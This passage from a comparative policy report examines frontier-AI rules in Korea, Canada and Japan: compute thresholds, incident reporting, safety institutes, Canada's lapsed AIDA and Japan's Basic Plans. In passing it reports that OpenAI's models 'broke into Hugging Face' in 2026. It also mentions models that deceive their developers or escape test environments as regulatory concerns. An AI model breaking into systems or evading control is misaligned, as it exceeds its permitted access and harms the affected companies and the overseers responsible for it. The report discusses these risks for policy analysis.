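| An update | One month after a change increases the risk, or after new risks come to light |
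| Notice that a safety incident has occurred | 24 hours after learning of it |
| Report on the initial response | 7 days after that notice |
| Report on the cause, the harm and measures against a repeat | 15 days after that notice |

The three-month period appears to start when the developer itself finds that its model qualifies. A company that concludes its model poses no broad and serious risk has nothing to submit, so the ministry may never see its reasoning.

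BSA says the incident deadlines are too short, and compares them with the usual 15 days in California. The criticism is fair for the last report, because finding the cause of a complicated failure can take months. The 24-hour notice is easier to meet than it sounds, because it only has to record that something has happened. California also requires notice within 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

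BSA's criticism of the definition is stronger. The draft notice defines a safety incident partly as a risk to someone's life, body or fundamental rights that has materialised. The rights protected by Korea's constitution include honour, privacy and choice of occupation, so a chatbot that invents a scandal about a shopkeeper might start the 24-hour reporting period. BSA warns that developers could respond by assessing fewer risks so that they have less to report.

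The breadth has advantages too. California's definition covers loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury, with a separate clause for models that deceive their developers. Nobody died when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the draft notice would arguably have required a report within a day if the models had met Korea's conditions and read Korean users' private files.

Eichen describes a developer under the act as a company that develops *and provides* AI, so Article 32 may not cover a model that its maker is still testing or reserves for its own staff. A bank falls outside the high-impact rules by much the same argument. The omission seems worse for frontier risk, because a model can get out of control before anyone sells it.

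### The AI Safety Institute

Self-assessment is more useful if a competent body can check it. In Korea, that body could be the AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the act. Article 12 of the act now covers the institute, according to the official English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Lee notes that the law gives the institute the task of researching and analysing safety risks, and the law firm Cooley says its tasks also include developing standards.

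*AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026), Jeong Hyun-jung's report on a visit to the institute in Seongnam, south of Seoul, describes how it tests the newest Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, threats to national security and autonomous action by agents. The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, gave a fuller account in a November 2026 interview with Kim Dong-won (김). The institute has assessed models in the government's programme to build home-grown foundation models, and it helped check AI that the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly were about to use.

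The tests are changing. The director wants to watch agents complete whole tasks with real tools in a simulated environment, because a list of fixed questions shows how a model answers but not what an agent will do. In a cyber test, the AI would look for a weakness, get into the system and reach a target, not just solve separate security puzzles. Such tests are long, must be repeated many times and use a lot of computing. The institute also tests in Korean, because the same model can give safer answers in one language than in another.

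The director said the institute cannot approve or stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide. It also has no guaranteed access to models before release. He said companies don't grant access just because testers want it, and he hopes to obtain it through diplomacy and new rules. He also wants procedures for getting information about accidents abroad that harm Korean users. Article 32 requires developers to send paperwork to the minister, but he evidently does not regard it as a way to get access to the models.

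Safety funding is also short. Park Jong-jin (박, 2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports figures that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained from the ministry. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure next year, and less than 30 billion won, about $20 million, on safety and trust. The safety budget is roughly the cost of training one model at the EU's threshold, and the institute is only one of the things it might have to fund.

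Outsiders have had little chance to judge the institute's work because it kept its results private from the start. In June 2026 it decided to publish them gradually, including results for open-source models, ZDNet Korea reported.

### Has any model qualified?

When the act took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all three conditions, according to Jie. Since then, no official has publicly named a model that does, and no developer has announced that it submitted results under Article 32.

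A developer could have filed without anyone outside the ministry knowing, because submissions go to the minister and Eichen mentions no duty to publish them. The ministry is also doing little to check compliance. According to the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, it is holding off on most investigations this year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. The duties still apply, and the ministry can still issue corrective orders.

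Still, the January view looks out of date. Any developer that can keep 50,000 fast chips running for a month can meet the compute condition. Park Jong-jin mentioned in September that people were citing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the first example of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of mental work. A model with that reputation would very likely count as state of the art under the advanced-technology condition. The harm condition is therefore the most likely ground for leaving such a model out of the category, but the ministry would have to explain why a model with advanced hacking skills poses no broad and serious risk.

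### A compute rule with two exits

Korean coverage, including Kim Dong-won's (김), tends to present Article 32 as a mixture. The news agency Newsis describes a "risk line" beyond which extra duties apply, and compares it with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for outside checks when AI reaches a certain level of ability.

The law combines a compute threshold with two other conditions, and a model must meet all three. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore falls outside the category, however dangerous it is shown to be. The other two conditions can only exclude models that meet the compute threshold, so in practice the rule is based on compute. Amodei's checkpoints would instead be triggered by what a model can do.

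Korea makes exceeding the compute threshold a separate requirement, whereas in the EU it only creates a presumption of capability. Korea's drafters may have considered a looser rule, since Baker Botts understood the September 2025 package to cover both systems above the threshold and systems "otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. The decree's three conditions include no such alternative.

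Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that, before the act took effect, many critics thought the safety duties covered far too little and civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would make Korean AI less competitive. The companies' complaint is weak as it applies to Article 32 if the government is right that the article applies to no one. BSA expects the working group on amendments to reconsider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

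### The Kim Sung-won bill

On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced an amendment that would also let the state designate and manage AI models likely to cause serious danger to national security or public safety. According to Ahn (안), they argue that high-performance models have made new kinds of threat real, while the current law contains only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks proper safety management or cyber defence for high-risk models. Kim's office says the aim is to protect critical infrastructure and the public.

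The argument overlooks Article 32, a separate safety regime for powerful models. The regime sets a high computing threshold, leaves assessment to developers and appears to cover no models yet. Letting officials designate models would fix the threshold problem, since they could act on evidence that a model is dangerous without first counting the operations used to train it.

But officials would need that evidence, and the institute most likely to provide it cannot require access to a model before release. Without a right of access, the state could designate open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, and models that have already caused problems. It would struggle to designate a closed foreign model before it causes any.

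On 7 August, two of the nine recent bills to amend the act were open for public comment and seven were with the National Assembly's science and ICT committee. Ahn does not say which group Kim's bill was in, and no later progress on it has been made public.

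## Canada's failed bill: high-impact systems and general-purpose models

Canada drafted rules for "high-impact" AI well before Korea adopted the term. In June 2022 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, tabled Bill C-27, whose third part was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The original version placed duties on companies with high-impact systems but left officials to decide later which systems those were. Amendments proposed in November 2023 listed seven classes of high-impact use and added separate duties for general-purpose systems.

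### The 2022 version

The original text defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria set in regulations, but those regulations had not been written. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, anyone who designed, developed, offered or ran an AI system would have had to determine whether it was high-impact. If it was, they would have had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that their measures worked, publish a plain-language description and notify the minister of any material harm. The act would have applied to private firms trading across provincial or national borders. It exempted federal institutions, as well as products controlled by the defence minister or the intelligence agencies.

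"Harm" meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that Canadian human rights law prohibits, such as race or sex. Champagne's amendments kept both definitions.

The industry department published a companion document on 13 March 2023, as Deeth Williams Wall's *Government of Canada publishes a companion document* records. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who testified on the bill, saw it as an attempt to answer critics who complained that "high-impact" had no definition (Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, lists the proposed factors). The document, the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, named seven things that officials would consider:

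- evidence of risks to health, safety or human rights, including from unintended uses;
- the severity of the possible harm;
- the scale of use;
- harm that has already occurred;
- whether people can realistically opt out;
- the age of the people affected, and imbalances in their economic or social position;
- whether another law already deals with the risk.

The opt-out factor is a good one, and Korea's draft decree had no equivalent criterion. A borrower rejected by one bank's software can try another bank, but that won't help if every bank buys the same software.

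Officials also gave examples of systems that interested them: software that screens people for credit or jobs, biometric systems, online recommendation systems, and systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving cars and hospital triage. None of this was in the bill, so it was not legally binding. The government planned to spend two years after the bill passed consulting on and drafting regulations, so the act would take effect in 2025 at the earliest.

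### Why the government wanted a flexible definition

The government argued that regulations could describe the relevant systems more precisely than a statute, match the EU's act (then still a draft) and be updated as the technology changed. It also wanted to avoid burdening AI firms whose products posed little risk. Champagne later pointed to Canada's laws on hazardous products and the transport of dangerous goods, which work in a similar way.

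The comparison with dangerous goods law is only partly convincing. Members of Parliament who vote for such a law know roughly what will go on the list, such as explosives and corrosive acids, but "high-impact" could have meant a triage system, a social media feed or a spreadsheet that ranks salespeople.

The argument for flexibility has some support, though. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Champagne tabled the bill, and a list fixed in June 2022 might well not have covered it.

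### Seven classes of use

Committee members had to press for the second version, adopting a motion on 28 September 2023 that asked for the draft amendments. They received a description in October and the full text on 28 November, with a letter and a guide to the reasons for the changes from Champagne's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Under the new definition, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a class listed in a schedule to the act.

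| Class | Uses covered | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Employment | Recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion, training, transfer and dismissal | AI can repeat past discrimination |
| 2. Services | Whether a person gets a service, of what type, at what cost and in what order | Hidden unfair criteria, such as refusing service by neighbourhood |
| 3. Biometrics | Identifying people, unless they consent in order to prove who they are; assessing behaviour or state of mind | Privacy, bias and psychological harm |
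| 4. Online content | Moderating content on platforms and search engines, or ranking it | Influence on expression and society at large |
| 5. Health care and emergency services | Uses such as triage and health advice, but not medical devices that existing law covers | Health, safety and discrimination |
| 6. Courts and administrative bodies | Decisions about a person who is a party to a case | Power over people's freedom and rights |
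| 7. Policing | Helping peace officers carry out their law enforcement duties | Effects of police power on human rights |

AIDA did not regulate government departments, but Champagne included the last two classes because private firms build many of the systems that courts and police use.

Canada's list covered more decisions about individuals than Korea's does. It included personnel decisions after hiring, which Jeon Jong-deok's bill would add in Korea, and its second class clearly covered insurance premiums, which Korean lawyers cannot confidently classify. The Canadian bill would also have covered the bank in Seoul that screens borrowers with its own software, because the bill's duties applied to anyone who managed a system's operations in interprovincial or international trade, whether or not they provided AI to anyone else.

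Canada's list was narrower than Korea's on physical infrastructure, leaving out energy, water, nuclear plants and vehicles, all of which Korea's covers. The companion document had mentioned self-driving cars, but the list omitted them, possibly because Canada already has a motor vehicle safety law.

Korea also considers whether a system in a listed field could have a significant effect. The Canadian schedule did not include this second test, so even a tool for scheduling staff training might have counted as high-impact. The department responded that duties would scale with risk and a low-risk use would need only minimal effort. The bill would have let the cabinet add, change or delete classes by regulation after considering, among other things, how severe the possible effects were and whether another law already dealt with them adequately.

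### The duties for general-purpose systems

The amendments defined a general-purpose system as an AI system "designed for use, or that is designed to be adapted for use", across "many fields and for many purposes and activities". These could include purposes "not contemplated during the system's development". The definition depends on the designer's intent and does not mention computing power, number of users or capability. A system could be both general-purpose and high-impact, for example if its maker also intended it for use in hiring.

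Before offering such a system in Canada for the first time, the person responsible had to:

- put measures in place for the data used to develop it;
- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use;
- take steps to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and test whether those steps worked;
- build in features that let people oversee it;
- write a plain-language description of its abilities, limits and risks;
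- make its best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise its output as AI-generated, unaided or with free software;
- get a qualified third party to assess whether it had met these requirements.

The last duty is surprisingly strict, given that the amendments did not require an outside assessment for high-impact systems and Korea's guideline lets a developer's own employees assess even the largest models.

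The bill would then have required the system's operator to monitor it, keep testing its safeguards and ensure human oversight. If there were reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm, or safeguards too weak to prevent it, the operator would have had to investigate. If the suspicion proved right, the operator would have had to report to an AI and Data Commissioner and shut the system down until it had better safeguards. The same rule applied to high-impact systems, where the department said it covered near misses in which only luck or outside intervention had prevented the harm.

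Any change that created different risks, or made the public description inaccurate, would have made the product a new system with its own set of duties. A developer that gave its chatbot control of a web browser would presumably have had to meet all the duties again, including the outside assessment. That seems right for a change of that size. But developers update their chatbots constantly, so the burden would have depended largely on how strictly officials interpreted "different".

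### How far the bill reached frontier risk

The bill would have required a developer to assess foreseeable misuse of its product, take precautions against it and test those precautions. By late 2023 it was easy to foresee that someone would ask a chatbot to write malware or explain how to make a poison. If a model's advice had led to a fatal poisoning, that would plainly have been harm to an individual.

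But the drafters' reasons for the general-purpose duties mostly concerned disinformation, fake media and the unpredictable ways people use versatile tools. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, had already named weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking and the evasion of human control as dangers. The Canadian amendments, which came four weeks later, named none of these, and a developer could have produced an assessment of bias and fake images without testing for any of them.

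AIDA's definition of harm was also poorly suited to frontier risk. It counted damage and loss only when an individual suffered them, but when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the immediate victim was a company. A similar break-in might have caused no "harm" unless users also lost money or property. The duties began only when a system came onto the market or into commercial use, so a model that escaped its developer's test environment before release would probably have been outside the act. The department presented this starting point as a clarification that firms need not demonstrate compliance during research.

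The duties in the bill did not depend on a model's size or capability. A student's all-purpose chatbot, if offered commercially across Canada, would have been subject to the same duties as the most capable model in the world. A very powerful but specialised model could have been subject to none. For example, a system built only to design proteins is not general-purpose, and it fell into none of the seven classes unless its maker intended it for health care. The cabinet and the minister could have written different rules for different categories of system, including a stricter tier for frontier models, but the bill did not require them to.

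The bill was at its most detailed on the division of responsibility. Suppose a Toronto insurer sets premiums with a system that a Vancouver startup built on an American company's model:

- The American company, if it offered the model for use in high-impact systems, had to take measures on data, reduce the risk of biased output and supply a model card, a short document describing the model.
- The startup had to assess foreseeable uses, test its safeguards, make the system reliable and write a manual. It also had to ensure that the model met the act's standards, even if the American company had never been subject to them.
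- The insurer had to monitor the system, collect feedback, publish a description and report serious harm. If it had good reason to believe that the startup had skipped a step, it had to see that the step was done.

This chain of duties would have protected the insurer's customers better than Korea's rules protect a loan applicant. It was weak on frontier risk because the model developer's duty mentioned bias but not harm. If the American company had also offered a chatbot to Canadians, it would have owed the full general-purpose duties for that chatbot.

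It was less clear how the bill applied to open-weight models. In the companion document, officials said that publishing a model brought no obligations, because a model alone is not a complete AI system. The amendments added duties for models, but only for those offered for use in high-impact systems. A company that published only a model's weights could have argued that the general-purpose duties fell on whoever used the weights to build a chatbot. Sookman read the amendments more broadly and warned that they would cover open-source developers, in Canada and abroad, who had no organisation capable of complying.

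### Penalties and powers

*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets the old and new texts side by side. Champagne did not change the maximum penalties, which are in Canadian dollars. For a company, the limit was the greater of the two figures. Prosecutors could use the full criminal procedure ("on indictment") or a simpler one ("summary conviction").

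| Offence | Company, on indictment | Company, summary conviction | Individual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking the duties in sections 6 to 12, or obstructing or misleading the authorities | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue | $5 million or 2% | A fine set by the court, or up to $50,000 on summary conviction |
| Using unlawfully obtained personal information for AI; releasing AI that causes serious harm, knowingly or recklessly; releasing AI to defraud the public | $25 million or 5% | $20 million or 4% | Prison for up to five years less a day, a fine, or both; on summary conviction, up to two years less a day, up to $100,000, or both |

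For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fines on indictment would have been $600 million and $1 billion. A company could have defended itself against the first group of charges by showing that it had taken due care. The bill also provided for administrative fines, which a regulator can impose without a prosecution, but the government would first have had to write regulations for them.

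The offence of releasing harmful AI would have covered frontier models because it applied to any AI system, whether or not it was listed as high-impact. If a company's tests had shown that a model would probably help users kill people, and the company had released it and someone had died, prosecutors would have had a case. But the offence required harm to be "likely", which would have excluded a model with a one-in-a-hundred chance of contributing to a disaster, even though most people would want somebody to stop its release.

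The amendments would have let the minister order a company to withdraw a general-purpose system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its use created a risk of imminent and serious harm, even if the company had broken no rule. The Commissioner could have required a company to hand over its own assessment of whether its system was high-impact or general-purpose, and could have tested the system during an audit. An audit required reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, so the Commissioner would not have had a general right to examine models before release, but would still have had more power than Korea's AI Safety Institute has.

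### The objections

Sookman's main complaint was that the 2022 text was "a shell of a law", because members of Parliament could not tell which systems it would regulate, or how, and were leaving those decisions to the department. The schedule partly addressed this by listing the uses the government had in mind, but Sookman thought it settled little because the classes were so broad and had no threshold of harm. "Services", for example, could include banking, insurance and nearly everything that people buy online.

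The other half of the complaint still applied after the amendments. Of the nine requirements that a general-purpose system had to meet before release, all but the duty to test the safeguards referred to regulations that did not yet exist. The government could reply that technical detail belongs in regulations, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Sookman would have accepted considerable delegation if the bill had set principles to guide it, as a British private bill of the time did. That was a reasonable request, but the amendments set such principles only for changes to the schedule.

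He also objected that there had been very little public debate before the government introduced the bill. Bianca Wylie and a co-author, writing for the Canadian think tank CIGI, called the bill poorly conceived and rushed, and wanted Parliament to stop it. The government promised wide consultation on the regulations and said the amendments came from feedback it had received. But a consultation on regulations cannot change who the regulator is or which firms have duties. The committee was about halfway through its hearings when it received the new text, and many witnesses had already commented on a version the government no longer wanted.

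Sookman raised a separate objection to the fourth class, online content, and wanted it removed from the bill, although he regards misinformation on digital platforms as one of the greatest risks to democracy. He argued that ranking and moderation involve freedom of speech, that the EU's act did not treat them as high-risk, and that Parliament should deal with them in its planned law on online harms. The department answered that recommendation systems shape what people see, can silence minorities whose speech the software misreads, and can harm children. The department had a case for regulating feeds, but a weaker one for doing so through a list that cabinet could rewrite. The class would also have given American platforms a grievance when Ottawa was already at odds with them and with US trade negotiators over its digital rules.

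The last main objection was that Canada would be out of step with its trading partners. The department had moved closer to them by basing its definition of AI on the OECD's, modelling its rules for modified systems on the EU's, and starting duties when a product reached the market. Sookman replied that the EU kept its heaviest general-purpose duties for models above its compute threshold, whereas Canada's bill did not distinguish harmless systems from dangerous ones. He thought foreign developers might keep products out of Canada. He was right about the general-purpose rules, which burdened small developers without requiring anything extra of the largest. He also pointed out that copying the EU more closely would have been risky because the European text was not yet final.

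Sookman also thought that the Commissioner could not be independent as an official inside the industry department, whose job is to promote AI. The amendments gave the Commissioner investigative powers and let the Commissioner refuse a minister's request for an unjustified audit, but they kept the office inside the department.

### How the bill died

Bill C-27 combined privacy and AI legislation from the start. In the second-reading debate, the Bloc Québécois wanted to split the bill, the Conservatives wanted the AI part rewritten as its own bill, and the New Democrats asked for a separate vote on it, according to a computer-generated digest on openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) page. The AI part passed in a separate vote on 24 April 2023. The whole bill then went to the industry committee, where it stayed for more than 20 months.

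*Bill C-27* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, shows that the committee was already studying the bill when the minister sent it a largely new AI act. The committee then had to finish the privacy reforms before it could reach the AI part. From late September 2024, a dispute over documents about a federal green-technology fund took up most of the House of Commons' time, so it would have been hard to get a final vote even if the bill had been finished.

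On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the governor general prorogued Parliament on his advice until 24 March. When a new session begins, the House can agree to restore a lapsed bill at the stage it had reached. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, ended that possibility by calling an election the day before Parliament was due to return.

The bill died when Parliament was prorogued, but the government had made it vulnerable by combining the AI provisions with other legislation and leaving the high-impact categories to be defined later. A separate AI bill that defined them from the start might have passed in two and a half years. After the election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

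### What Canada has instead

The closest Canada has come to rules for advanced models is a voluntary code on generative AI, which Champagne launched in September 2023 and which was meant to apply until AIDA took effect. Signatories agree to assess foreseeable harm, including malicious use, before release. They also agree to test their systems adversarially, look for cybersecurity weaknesses, publish what the systems can and cannot do, and monitor them for harmful uses after release. Developers of systems open to the public are supposed to arrange outside audits before release.

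The code addresses malicious use more explicitly than the bill did. But a company that breaks it faces no penalty, and the first signatories were mostly Canadian firms such as Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus, and did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, refused to sign and said Canada needed builders more than referees.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs a research programme for the institute, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. The institute has no statutory basis and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. AIDA would have given the Commissioner a limited form of that power.

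The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before automating decisions about the public. The answers place the system on one of four levels according to its likely effect on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive is a use-based rule with a graded test of seriousness, which AIDA's schedule lacked, but it binds the government, not private companies.

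The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which regulates banks and insurers, published its final guideline on model risk, including AI, in September 2025. The guideline takes effect in May 2027.

Carney announced a new national AI strategy in Toronto on 4 June 2026. The government plans to get more Canadians using AI through free training, and to legislate on chatbot safety and surveillance pricing, which uses personal data to set the price each customer sees (Karadeglija, *New federal AI strategy looks to close ‘adoption gap,’ build public trust*, 2026). Ha found that the strategy emphasises jobs, adoption and sovereignty (*PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, 2026). Conservatives and independent experts complained that the 50-page document was very short on details (Global News, *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy,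 from timelines to job impacts*, 2026).

The government has since split the subjects that C-27 combined into separate bills. It introduced a privacy bill in June, according to Karadeglija's *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026), and an online safety bill, C-34, on 10 June. C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, covers both online platforms and chatbots, which is close to what Sookman asked for in 2023. It would be among the first Canadian statutes to place direct safety duties on chatbot operators, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026).

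Those duties would require operators to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, and to have emergency measures for users in crisis, according to the Government of Canada's summary of *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Operators would also publish safety plans. The summary does not mention tests for hacking ability or for help with weapons, and the duties apply to a chatbot service, not to the model behind it. If a bank connected the same model to its own software, the bill would probably not require anything of the developer.

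Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called C-34 an important first step whose effectiveness depends on the details, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* page still listed the bill at second reading in late August. C-34 had not lapsed as C-27 did, since the same session was still sitting on 29 October, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Debates (Hansard) No. 158* (2026). But it shares one of C-27's problems, because the services it regulates will depend largely on regulations still to come, according to the law firm BD&P's briefing *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*.

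## Japan: a law without risk categories

Japan's AI Promotion Act has no equivalent of Korea's eleven items or Canada's seven classes. It sets no compute threshold and imposes no fines. When the government drafted it, officials believed that existing laws dealt with most of the harm AI can do, so they thought a new law should promote the technology and help ministers learn about problems and respond to them. Officials have since changed their minds about the most capable models. In November 2026 a government panel outlined an amendment that would impose safety duties on the firms that provide these models, with penalties for firms that defy the state.

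### How Japan settled on promotion

Some of the earliest Japanese proposals were about frontier models. In February 2024 Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024), lawyers and academics working with a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), proposed in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* a frontier-model law with penalties. They noted that Europe, the United States and China were already moving that way, and warned that without binding rules Japan's regulators would get information from developers later than those elsewhere. Three months later a government discussion paper, the AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), still had separate headings for developers of "high-impact, high-risk" AI and for the firms that provide or use it.

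The category was dropped at the next stage. A study group met seven times from July 2024, heard from 15 researchers and companies, and reported in February 2025. The official summary of its interim report (2025) says that many people in Japan felt uneasy about AI and that the country lagged behind others in developing and using it. The group recommended a mix of laws and guidelines. Common principles from the OECD and the G7 would apply to everyone, existing laws would deal with specific harms, and the government would study what was going wrong. The group also wanted officials to keep reviewing the rules as new risks appeared.

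The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) shows how existing laws apply to AI. Two road laws cover self-driving cars, the Civil Aeronautics Act covers drones, and the Penal Code and a law on unauthorised computer access cover hacking. This approach works well where a regulator already knows the field. The aviation authority, for example, can ground an unsafe drone without a definition of high-risk AI. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model, which may have no obvious regulator until it causes harm.

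### What the Act contains

Parliament passed the Act in May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. The table sets out the main provisions, following the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

| Provision | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Article 3 | Principles, including national research ability, competitiveness, transparency to prevent misuse, and international leadership |
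| Article 7 | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI must cooperate with government measures |
| Article 13 | The government issues guidelines that follow international norms |
| Article 16 | The government gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice |
| Article 18 | The cabinet adopts an AI Basic Plan |
| Articles 19–25 | An AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the plan and coordinates policy; the prime minister chairs it and every other minister belongs to it |
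| Supplementary Article 2 | The government reviews the Act as technology, society and foreign policy change |

Article 2 defines AI as technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement. The Act does not divide AI into risk tiers, so a spam filter and a frontier model have the same legal status. It has no provisions on notice or explanation, so someone refused a loan by a bank's software would have to rely on privacy and banking law.

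In the official translation of Article 7, businesses are to "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient, but they "must cooperate" with government measures. English summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, usually describe the article as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate". The stronger wording changes little in practice, because the Act attaches no consequence to refusal. Similarly, the headquarters can ask private firms for help if it finds this "particularly necessary", but it cannot compel them.

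Article 16, the government's main tool for dealing with harm, lets officials study any trend in AI, but the cases they analyse are those in which wrongful or inappropriate use has already infringed someone's rights. A model that could help someone make a weapon, but hasn't yet, is covered only by the general provision on trends.

### Pressure without fines

The government usually responds by making a public request. The best-known one concerned Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released on 30 September 2025. Users soon made clips with characters from Japanese anime and games, because OpenAI allowed this unless rights holders opted out. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control, in a system closer to asking their permission first. A week later Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister responsible for AI and intellectual property strategy, said that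 the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to do anything that could infringe copyright. The app began refusing many prompts that named well-known characters.

Tokyo got much of what it wanted, but its request was probably only part of the reason. Altman's promise came before Kiuchi's announcement, and Hollywood's trade association was complaining at the same time. The case was also easy because anyone with the app could see the problem, whereas officials can't see so readily whether a model has become good at hacking power companies.

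The government has since tried to turn such requests into general principles. In August 2026 it released draft rules that urge developers to disclose how they collect training data, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*. The rules are not legally binding. *Akahata* (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, called them gutted and said they neglected rights holders.

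Lawyers disagree about the government's power to publicly name firms. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reads Article 16 as letting officials publish the name of a business that violates its obligations under the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious and relies on Japanese press reports that such a power is likely. Article 16 doesn't mention publishing names, so the power would have to come from its closing phrase, "other necessary measures". The Future of Privacy Forum thinks publicity could be a powerful deterrent because Japanese business culture values reputation. That seems right for Japanese firms, but less so for foreign AI laboratories whose customers are mostly outside Japan.

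The government also has influence as a buyer of AI. A May 2025 guideline covers how ministries should manage risk when they buy and use generative AI. Ministries are a large customer, with 180,000 government employees taking part in GENAI, the state's in-house AI programme. A developer that displeased the Cabinet Office would risk losing that business.

In Japan, only sector laws already carry real penalties. In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission cautioned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent, and told it to explain in Japanese how it used personal data. The commission can follow a warning with an order, and defying the order is a crime. In 2026 parliament relaxed the consent rules for personal data that firms use only for AI development and similar statistical work, and created penalties for firms that break the conditions.

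### "Advanced AI systems" in the voluntary documents

The closest phrase to "frontier model" in Japanese soft law is "most advanced AI systems", which comes from the Hiroshima AI Process that the G7 countries started under Japan's chairmanship in May 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of these systems, which include the leading foundation models and generative AI. The code has no numerical threshold or test, so each developer decides whether it is covered. Under the code, developers should assess whether their systems could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations, interfere with critical infrastructure, or copy themselves and train other models. California's legislators later wrote much the same concerns into binding law.

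In Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, first issued in April 2024, two ministries use the same phrase when they ask firms involved with advanced AI systems to follow the Hiroshima principles on top of the advice for everybody else. Version 1.2, from March 2026, added AI agents, along with robots and other machines that act in the physical world, according to the consultancy TIMEWELL. An expert group has been revising the guidelines' list of risks since August. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports that the group's secretariat has kept the briefing papers for all three meetings private.

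The G7 added a reporting scheme in December 2024. A developer fills in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions ask:

- how the developer identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages those risks and protects its systems from theft and attack;
- what it publishes about its advanced systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it marks AI-generated content;
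- what safety research it does, and how its work serves wider human interests.

By March 2026, 25 organisations had answered, nine of them Japanese. Nobody checks the answers, and a firm that does not take part faces no penalty beyond possible embarrassment. The scheme is still useful to a government with no right to demand documents, because the published answers give officials something specific to ask about.

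### The Basic Plan and its early revision

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. It centred on investment and adoption under the slogan "Trustworthy AI", with more than a trillion yen for AI, according to TIMEWELL. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already asked for a fuller version by the following summer. By then officials thought the situation had changed significantly, and the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, attributes the change mainly to agents that plan, act, check their results and try again.

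The second plan is still mostly about using AI, and most of its measures concern robots, data centres, skills and labour shortages. But it repeatedly mentions "highly capable frontier AI", which it does not define, and treats such models as a danger to national security.

The plan describes cyberattack in more detail than any other danger. Officials worry about AI agents that can find a weakness on their own, then build, run and revise an attack. Their response also relies heavily on AI. Under a package called Project YATA-Shield, the government will use frontier models to look for flaws in its own critical systems and will send alerts to operators of critical infrastructure, starting with sectors such as finance. The strategy is sensible, but it gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with the foreign firms that make the best models, while the plan elsewhere warns against depending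 too much on any one country or company.

The plan never uses the term "loss of control". It comes closest when it refers to large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions and proposes adding guardrails and designing control functions into models. It covers terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials only as a threat that the police and other agencies should get better at handling.

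The government's most important promise was to run its Article 16 studies more nimbly and to keep reviewing the AI Act itself. The review began in earnest in October.

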